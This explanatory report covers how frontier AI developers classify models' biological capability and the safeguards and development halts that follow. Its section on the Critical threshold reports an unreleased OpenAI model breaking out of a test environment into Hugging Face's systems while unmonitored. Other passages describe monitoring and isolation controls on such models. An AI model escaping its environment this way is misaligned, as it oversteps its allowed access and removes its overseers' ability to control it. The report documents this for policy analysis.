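# High but not critical: how AI developers classify biological capability and what safeguards follow

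## Capability, risk and safeguards: the background

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for the ability to help someone cause harm on a very large scale. Biology is one of the areas they test. A company uses the results to rate the model, and the rating determines which protections the company must have ready before release or, at the top of the scale, during development. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses two ratings, High and Critical, and a model can fall short of both. OpenAI applies the ratings separately to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

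Most of the public evidence comes from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it promises to do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example, and a companion document (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a particular model, describing the model's safety tests and the protections around it.

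OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical (the top rating) in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. A reader may ask why a model dangerous enough for the top rating in one area does not get it in every area, and why the model is on sale.

A model's ratings can differ between areas because each rating covers one area and models do not improve evenly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the earliest version of its policy, made this point, which is why OpenAI's commitments take effect when any single category rises. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, the Critical rating in cybersecurity means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person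 guiding each step. Yet Astra missed OpenAI's mark on a test of how mutations change a protein's function.

### What a rating measures

Capability is what a model can do for someone when no safeguards are in place. Risk is the chance and likely size of harm once people can use the model. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to reduce that risk.

Cars illustrate the difference between capability, risk and safeguards. A car's top speed is a capability, which engineers can measure on an empty track with the speed limiter switched off. The chance of a fatal crash on public roads is a risk, and it depends on who drives, which roads they use and how many other fast cars are already on them. Speed limiters, driving licences and speed cameras are safeguards. Fitting a limiter makes the car safer to sell but doesn't change the engine.

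OpenAI's High and Critical ratings describe a model's capability. In the change log to its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability", and a model that reaches High stays High however many safeguards are added. OpenAI can still release such a model, but the rating obliges the company to show that its safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI puts a High model on the market, it has concluded that they are.

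Measuring a model's capability takes care because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a test looks much like ignorance. OpenAI's policy is therefore to test something close to what a determined attacker could get out of the model, with the strongest settings, the best available tools and almost no refusals. This often requires a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, which the public never receives. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI custom-trained such a version and gave it to outside biosecurity experts to probe.

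Astra's biology tests show how easily a model's safeguards can be mistaken for greater capability. OpenAI found that Astra refused noticeably more questions than earlier models on some of these tests. It counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound. Some reported scores then jumped, which OpenAI attributed mostly to the extra refusals rather than to new skill in biology.

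Unlike a measurement of a car's top speed, a capability test gives only a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or more computing time might draw out abilities that the testers missed. OpenAI acknowledges this in both system cards. This is one reason a company may apply a rating before it has proof that the rating is correct.

Risk is harder to measure than capability. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No benchmark measures the probability of such harm, which depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they would need, and what they could already get elsewhere. For this last reason, OpenAI's internal reviewers also consider the models other companies have released and how well those companies guard them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities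 in biology* (2025) acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. The capability scores are fairly reliable, but estimating danger from them is mostly a matter of expert judgement.

OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users under three claims it might try to establish: the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitoring catches misuse in time, and the people with access will not misuse it. It adds security controls because a thief who copied the model would escape most of the other protections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the models before Astra, no single layer has to be perfect because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and a barrier at each step can stop an attacker who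 has already got past one.

OpenAI bases the decision on two internal reports. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report, and a group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report then describes how harm could occur, which protections address each route, how well they work and what risk remains. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside specialists contribute evidence at several points, but OpenAI itself classifies the model.

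### Why biology is a difficult case

Much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good and harmful ends. OpenAI gives the examples of reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding lab experiments, which can speed up work on drugs and vaccines but could also help someone recreate a biological threat. Because the harmful knowledge often can't be separated from the useful knowledge, a developer has to set limits based on how detailed an answer is or who is asking.

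The models are also general-purpose. The same system writes code, answers health questions and drafts letters, and nobody built it specifically for biology. ChatGPT agent, the first OpenAI product rated High in biology, was a tool for browsing the web, filling in spreadsheets and making slide decks. The rating is more awkward for the developer of such a model than it would be for the maker of specialised laboratory software, whose customers are mostly biologists. Nearly all users of a general-purpose model want something unrelated to pathogens, and any restriction has to avoid affecting them.

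Success in wet-lab work, which means hands-on experiments with cells, microbes and chemicals, depends in large part on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing and seldom write down. OpenAI built one of its test sets with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific to try to measure this knowledge. Some of the questions have answers that a person could find only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure.

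OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a lack of this practical skill, together with an inability to troubleshoot failed experiments, is one of the main barriers to a novice creating a known biological threat. Its tests for the High level focus on these abilities. The Critical level in biology concerns help to experts with highly dangerous new threats, or a process that runs without people, and the tests for it focus on creative ideation and biological design. The two levels therefore differ in kind as well as in degree, and a model could do very well on the High tests without getting far on the Critical ones.

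Experts disagree about whether a model that answers written questions about laboratory problems can also make a novice competent at practical laboratory work. In June 2025, OpenAI said that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

### From four levels to two

Until 2025, "High" in OpenAI's framework meant high risk. The December 2023 version rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI planned to score each model twice on the same tests, once without protections and once with them. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or below with protections, and develop it further only if it scored high or below. The categories were also different: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats taken together; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI described its thresholds at the time as speculative.

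OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in the version of April 15, 2025, saying they had played no operational part in the work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, defines High capabilities as those that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, made nuclear and radiological threats a subject for research, and moved safeguards out of the score and into a separate report.

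Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, accurately described this as a move from releasing nothing above "medium" risk to releasing high-risk models once safeguards are in place. This description can make the change sound larger than it was, because the old rule also allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if protections brought its score down to medium. The new rule changed the proof required. Previously, the protected model had to score lower on the same tests, whereas now the Safety Advisory Group has to be satisfied, on all the evidence it has, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This leaves more room for judgement, but it also lets the group count protections that tests of the model alone would not measure, such as account bans and restricted access.

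When the new framework came out, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. In June 2025 it still placed its o3 model below High but expected upcoming models to reach that level. On July 17 it treated ChatGPT agent as High, a first for any of its products in biology, as Fortune (2025) and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could together cross it. OpenAI then gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, and explained the decision in almost the same words.

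By July 2026 the rating had become routine. OpenAI gave it to all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In August, OpenAI kept the rating for the new versions of Sol and Luna.

| Model | Date | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Status in mid-2025 | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Below High |
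| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical |

OpenAI's models went from below High to Critical in cybersecurity in about fourteen months. They reached High in biology at the start of that period and were still rated High at the end, although they had become more capable. High covers a wide range of ability, from meaningful help to novices up to the point where the Critical definition begins, so two models with that rating may differ considerably.

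The step to Critical in cybersecurity also gives some idea of what a similar step in biology might involve. In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and on September 1 it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one form of training for its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and made internal isolation and monitoring much stricter. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, neither of which concerned biology: the evidence about Astra, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same post said that OpenAI would revise the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach extending beyond it, so the two-level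 scheme may change again.

### What developers leave out

The safeguards chapter of the Astra card is a public summary of a longer internal report. OpenAI says the rest of the report contains information that could help attackers. To test its protections at the High level, the company worked through three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It has not published the scenarios because they could be information hazards, meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads. A few trusted outside parties saw the material and gave feedback.

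Most people in the field would accept this reason, since a full description of how a safeguard works would also show people how to get around it. The public can learn what a test measures, how a model scored and what kinds of protection exist, but not the agents, procedures or attack scenarios, so any open discussion of the ratings has to proceed without those details. OpenAI also reserves the right to redact its disclosures to protect intellectual property, and outsiders usually can't tell which of the two reasons explains a gap in a system card.

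## What "High" and "Critical" mean in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI keeps its attack scenarios private but publishes its definitions in full. Its April 2025 framework defines each level of biological capability in one sentence, and whether a model qualifies depends on details of the wording.

### The two definitions

According to OpenAI, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what a novice can do with the model to what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

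A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which means high mortality and easy transmission. The second is that, once connected to tools and laboratory equipment, the model can carry out the full cycle of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention.

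| | High | Critical: novel-threat route | Critical: automation route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets help | A novice | An expert | The definition names no user |
| What gets made | A known biological or chemical threat | A highly dangerous novel threat | A regulated or novel biological threat |
| Work left for people | The novice does the work, with help | The expert does the work, with help | None, once the equipment is connected |

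Only one route to Critical requires the threat to be novel. A model that could produce an already regulated agent without human help would also be Critical, because no person would need the skill to make it.

OpenAI defines "novice" but not "expert." This matters because a recent PhD and the head of a virology laboratory are both experts by most standards, but the recent PhD would need much more help from a model to develop a novel threat. OpenAI also doesn't say how different a threat has to be from existing ones to count as novel.

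A model can get much better at helping novices and remain below Critical. Suppose one model enables a few novices in a hundred to do something they otherwise couldn't, and its successor enables half of them. The successor is far more dangerous, but both models are High because neither helps an expert develop a new threat or removes the need for people in the process. In principle, a model useful only to specialists could meet the Critical definition without meeting the High one.

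OpenAI drew the lines differently in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, summarised the earlier thresholds in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A model was High if it let someone with an introductory university course create a known threat, and Critical if it let anyone do so. It was also High if it enabled an expert to create a novel threat, and Critical if that threat was highly dangerous. Mowshowitz saw little difference between the High and Critical conditions for either kind of threat, and suggested putting both conditions at the same level. He thought the automation route, already in the 2023 text, was a clearly useful distinction.

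The 2025 rewrite removed both overlaps. For known threats, OpenAI kept only the High criterion, so a model that enabled complete beginners to create one would no longer be Critical for that reason. This raised the threshold for Critical considerably. For novel threats, OpenAI kept only the Critical criterion, so a model that helped an expert create a new but less dangerous threat now fits neither definition exactly.

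### What counts as meaningful help

Uplift is the usual word for the difference a model makes to what a person can achieve. Ideally, one would measure it by comparing two equally trained students, one with the model and one with the search engines, papers and software of 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The year 2021 also appears in OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track. One of the five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and for the same cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. The baseline separates what advanced AI has added from what was already possible.

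Fixing the baseline year means that small gains across releases add up, an advantage OpenAI does not spell out. If the company compared each model with whatever was on the market at the time, every release might look like a small step, and help to novices could grow very large without any single model reaching the threshold.

The drawback of a fixed 2021 baseline is that it gets older. By late 2026 a model can be High because of help that a novice could also get from a competitor's product, and the rating then reflects five years of progress across the industry. The baseline is also hard to test against, since nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. OpenAI nevertheless repeated it word for word in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document it wrote for regulators. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses a different year and compares models with its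 own researchers in 2024. A fixed year seems right for a warning level, which should stay the same while models improve, but it makes High a poor guide to how much any particular release has changed.

"Meaningful" is less precise than the 2021 baseline because OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for it, such as a success rate, an amount of time saved or a number of people helped. The governance framework uses three tiers, and its Tier 2 has the same definition as High, so its examples help show what "meaningful" covers. At Tier 2, OpenAI expects accurate, detailed information that resembles a conversation with a subject expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and leads to successful troubleshooting. Tier 1 includes finding relevant papers and giving general information that only an expert could act on.

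Tier 1 also includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures, so a model can give quite specific help and remain below High. The boundary falls somewhere between routine help and the kind an experienced colleague would give, and OpenAI staff still have to judge where.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, criticized this looseness in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when the 2025 version came out. Stein-Perlman called the new text clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", especially on safeguards, where OpenAI mostly doesn't say how sure it must be that a protection works. For that reason, Stein-Perlman wrote, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

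OpenAI says test scores should inform a rating but not determine it. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the available evidence, including the quality of the tests. This approach has some merit, because a precise cutoff score would encourage companies to meet the requirement without becoming safer. Mowshowitz, who also found the 2023 text too vague, warned that this can easily happen when a company treats safety requirements as boxes to tick. But the more a rating depends on judgement, the more outsiders have to trust the group, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members.

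### Three test cases

A model that explains textbook biology very well is below High, because the person in the comparison already has the textbooks, and a clearer explanation of them doesn't by itself enable anyone to make anything.

Neither definition accounts for how well a model teaches, though, and good teaching enlarges the group of people whom a High model could help. A person with no scientific background isn't a novice in OpenAI's sense, but a good tutor can turn that person into one. Mowshowitz noticed this in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory course in six months with its help and a digital textbook.

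A model that saves an expert time without enabling anything new is also below both levels, because the expert isn't a novice and the threat isn't novel. In 2023 such a model would have been rated Medium, which Mowshowitz summarized as meaningfully better assistance to experts. OpenAI has since abolished Medium, so the Preparedness Framework has no label for such a model, although the governance framework puts lower barriers for experts in Tier 1. Very large savings are harder to classify. If a model cut a project from twenty years to one, it would be odd to say it had enabled nothing new. OpenAI's "net new" criterion includes cost and scale, so a large enough saving could plausibly count as a new ability, but OpenAI doesn't say how large it must be.

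The hardest case to classify is a model that runs a benign experiment from start to finish, choosing the steps, operating the equipment and interpreting the results. On a literal reading, the model isn't Critical, because the automation route requires a regulated or novel biological threat and the experiment didn't produce one. But the ratings concern what a model can do, and much of the skill needed to run a harmless experiment may carry over to a harmful one. Evidence about the automation route will nearly always come from harmless work, because no responsible tester would ask a model to make a real threat.

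How much the benign experiment proves would depend on details such as whether people prepared the materials or rescued the run when it went wrong, and how its difficulty compared with that of the dangerous task. A successful run would be a weak reason to declare the model Critical immediately, but a good reason to order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, a slower investigation that can include expert testing and laboratory studies. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can order one when a model appears to be nearing Critical.

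### The harm and the duties at each level

OpenAI associates each level with a different kind of harm. At High, it expects attacks by non-state groups using existing biological and chemical threats to become more likely and more frequent. At Critical, its concern is the spread of the ability to create a new threat that could kill millions of people and seriously disrupt public life, with "few available societal safeguards". The lack of safeguards probably explains why the definitions emphasize novelty, since governments and hospitals have had time to prepare for at least some known threats but not for one that doesn't exist yet.

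The reasoning fits the automation route less well. OpenAI describes only the harm from novel threats, not what would follow if a machine could make a known threat without human help.

A High rating in biology triggers two duties:

- OpenAI must protect the model from theft with security controls at its High standard, such as tightly restricted access, strong login checks, constant monitoring and independent audits.
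- It must have safeguards against misuse at the same standard before anyone outside the company can use the model.

OpenAI must secure a High model while still developing it, but must protect against misuse only once it releases the model externally. A model that is High in biology and stays inside the company therefore needs good security but not the full set of protections against malicious users. In cybersecurity, High also requires protections against the model itself misbehaving when many employees use it, a requirement that the biology entry does not include.

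At Critical, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A thief or a malicious employee could cause harm with an unreleased model, and so could the model itself if it acted against instructions. The table of duties in the 2025 framework is stricter, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it wrote the framework, and the appendix with examples of protections covers only High. OpenAI also commits to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

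OpenAI can release a model rated High or Critical if the same internal review clears it. The main difference is that a Critical rating brings more obligations, and they apply at an earlier stage.

### Is the bar for Critical too high?

Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that the Critical thresholds were generally too high, especially for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and that a mistake there could be fatal. He wrote only that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear thresholds were "a bit of a mess" and not obviously too high or too low. OpenAI has since removed the "anyone" clause, so the case that the biology threshold is too high is stronger now than it was in 2023.

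Mowshowitz's argument about timing applies to every category. If a company stops when a model reaches Critical, it has already built a Critical model, which someone could steal. Mowshowitz wanted the company to stop earlier, when further training could plausibly make the model Critical.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that have. But the explicit requirement to halt appears only beside the Critical definition, and a rule based on forecasts works only if the forecasts are good. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the removal of the Low and Medium levels. Discussing persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the framework, he argued that a company has to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems.

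The argument for a high Critical threshold is that halting development is drastic and High already brings serious obligations. OpenAI reserves Critical for a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. If it lowered the threshold to include, for example, every model that speeds up expert research, it would have to stop development over dangers that ordinary safeguards might handle. This argument is reasonable as long as the High safeguards work and OpenAI notices in time when a model is approaching the Critical threshold.

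The Hugging Face incident is some reason to doubt the second condition. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

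### What happened when a model reached Critical

No model has reached Critical in biology, so the nearest precedent is Astra's cybersecurity rating. The cybersecurity definition also gives a model two ways to qualify: finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level. It released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

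| OpenAI's 2025 text | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | The 2025 version was still in force when Astra received the rating |
| Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and security | It announced stricter controls, paused Astra work that did not meet them, and let other Astra work continue |
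| Sufficient safeguards during development | It added isolation, encryption, and monitoring of all Astra work that used tools |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | It judged them sufficient on September 1 |

OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra during this period. Whether it broke its own rule depends on what "specified" means. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the new controls when it announced the problem, so the condition for lifting the halt was met almost at once. Under that reading, the halt then applied only to work that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI reported on August 18 that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

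On a stricter reading of the 2025 sentence, OpenAI should have had a written Critical standard before it let any work continue. According to the same post, OpenAI defined its new requirements and began implementing them over several weeks, while some training and evaluation continued. It later described many of the individual protections, but it has not published a general standard that outsiders could check them against. The stricter reading seems closer to the sentence's plain meaning, although OpenAI did follow the broader principle that a Critical model needs protection before release.

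OpenAI later described the two-week pause in training as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which makes the pause weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28, once new requirements were in place. That was three weeks after the first warning about Astra and four days before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

According to OpenAI, monitoring under the new controls used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors raised a top-priority alarm, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

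The case also suggests that OpenAI doesn't read its definitions strictly literally. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system. According to the system card, the security company Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still applied the rating, evidently without waiting for a demonstration against "many" critical systems. This suggests that it wouldn't wait for a finished biological threat either.

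The precedent may not fully apply to biology. A model that attacks computers can do damage by itself over a network, so cutting it off from the internet removes much of the danger during development. A model that is Critical by the novel-threat route would do harm through the knowledge it gave an expert, so the main concerns inside the company would be theft and employees with access. Software flaws can also be patched. OpenAI asked Astra to write patches for the flaws it had found and passed the findings to the software's makers, but OpenAI's account of the biological harm assumes that few defences would be available.

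OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology. It reported in September that it was developing four detailed scenarios for this level and had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. The discussions added to its list of possible safeguards, but OpenAI has not published a set it would consider sufficient.

### Has OpenAI revised the framework?

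OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was already under way. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections during research, internal use and public release.

OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. In 2025 it promised to review the document at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a published change. The April 2025 definitions of High and Critical biological capability therefore still apply, as does the instruction to halt development if a model becomes Critical in biology before OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

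## How Anthropic, Google, Meta and the law draw similar lines

Other developers also treat help to novices as a serious warning sign. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), found an emerging consensus on what it called "non-expert uplift". The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The Forum also described other ways to set a threshold, such as writing down a specific scenario, like a non-expert creating a biological weapon, and judging how much a model would contribute to it. A company can also set a maximum acceptable risk, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. This measures danger directly, but the Forum thought it hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Companies mix these approaches, which is one reason their levels don't match.

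### Anthropic: from safety levels to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It organized the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more dangerous. In October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company tied these protections to separate capability thresholds, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All its models then ran under ASL-2, which the company described as current industry best practice.

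Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule that out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It applied the stricter protections as a precaution and continued testing. OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent eight weeks later.

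Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, and safety levels no longer set the policy's requirements. In the July 2026 text (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the company says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, and admits that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

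The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own because, it says, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real problem, but Anthropic's approach leaves the strictest parts of the document mostly without commitments.

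Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2:

- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it.
- A model reaches CB-2 if it can take the place of the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

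Anthropic gives more detail about CB-2 than OpenAI gives about Critical. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would let this team get all the way from designing an agent to spreading it, which would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

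At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the protections it still calls ASL-3. These include automated filters, exemptions from the filters for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft. At CB-2, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

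For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends much stronger protections at CB-2. Even well-funded groups should be unlikely to reliably bypass a model's safeguards or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Meeting this standard would probably require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, which is meant to stop most attacks by leading state hacking groups.

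Neither column requires a developer to stop work when a model reaches CB-2, whereas OpenAI's framework requires a halt at Critical. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but that promise depends on a model's ability to automate AI research, not on its biological capability.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 wording on May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet on the kind of help required, because a model can give an expert team a great deal of assistance without replacing a world-leading specialist.

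### How Anthropic has rated its latest models

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and placed it below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The revised wording matters here because Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

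On September 1, 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company reached the same two conclusions. It said it was hard to be fully confident that any model had passed CB-1, and applied the rating conservatively. It gave four reasons for placing the model below CB-2:

- The model was weak at coming up with new ideas.
- Its strategic judgement was poor.
- It misjudged how reliable its technical claims were.
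- It made mistakes that took real expertise to catch.

Anthropic based this mostly on exercises with people. Biology experts who tried to plan an attack with the model's help gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A 4 would have meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models that score.

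Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and specialists in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease experts and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease experts scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

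CB-2 is about replacing specialists, so this result is directly relevant to it. The evidence is limited, however, because only five teams took part, the task was defensive, and nobody had to make the plans work in a laboratory. The specialists also noticed technical problems that the model missed.

Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, which restrict access to dual-use biology research. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, a gentic.news article about Mythos 5, argued that protecting a model at a level it has officially not reached exposes a flaw in the whole approach. Dangerous ability is hard to prove, so a company will tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. The article recommended intermediate warning levels that would push the decision towards caution. Its criticism of the threshold is fair, but the extra safeguards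 also reduce the harm if a company wrongly decides that a model hasn't crossed it.

Outside reviewers have asked for better evidence. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human exercises and commission independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026.

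Anthropic released version 5.2 two months later, on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a public model with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted one for approved organizations. Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. In a planning exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

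Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted these results and agreed that the model was below CB-2. But he complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed that conclusion, and he was not convinced that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI's Critical threshold has the same weakness.

### Google's Critical Capability Level

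Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, uses "critical" for something closer to OpenAI's High. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as a level of ability at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and sets the level at the minimum abilities the model would need.

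Google DeepMind's capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats depends on both how much a model helps an attacker and an estimate of the resulting harm. For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, published in November 2025, the company looked for scenarios in which the model could give attackers with low to medium resources meaningful uplift and so add to the expected harm "at a severe scale". It drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It warned that the resulting estimates were highly uncertain because so little historical data exists, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level.

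Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually means adding protections. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the threshold. This is sensible if the original test was too easy, but outsiders would need to see Google's reasoning to know whether it was.

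An alert therefore doesn't mean that a model has reached the Critical Capability Level. According to ConductAtlas, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had set off the alert for cybersecurity but had not reached the level.

Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its critical levels to the threats that it thought needed the most rigorous controls. In April 2026, an update to the same post added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe risks. These levels resemble the intermediate ones that gentic.news recommended. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain the difference.

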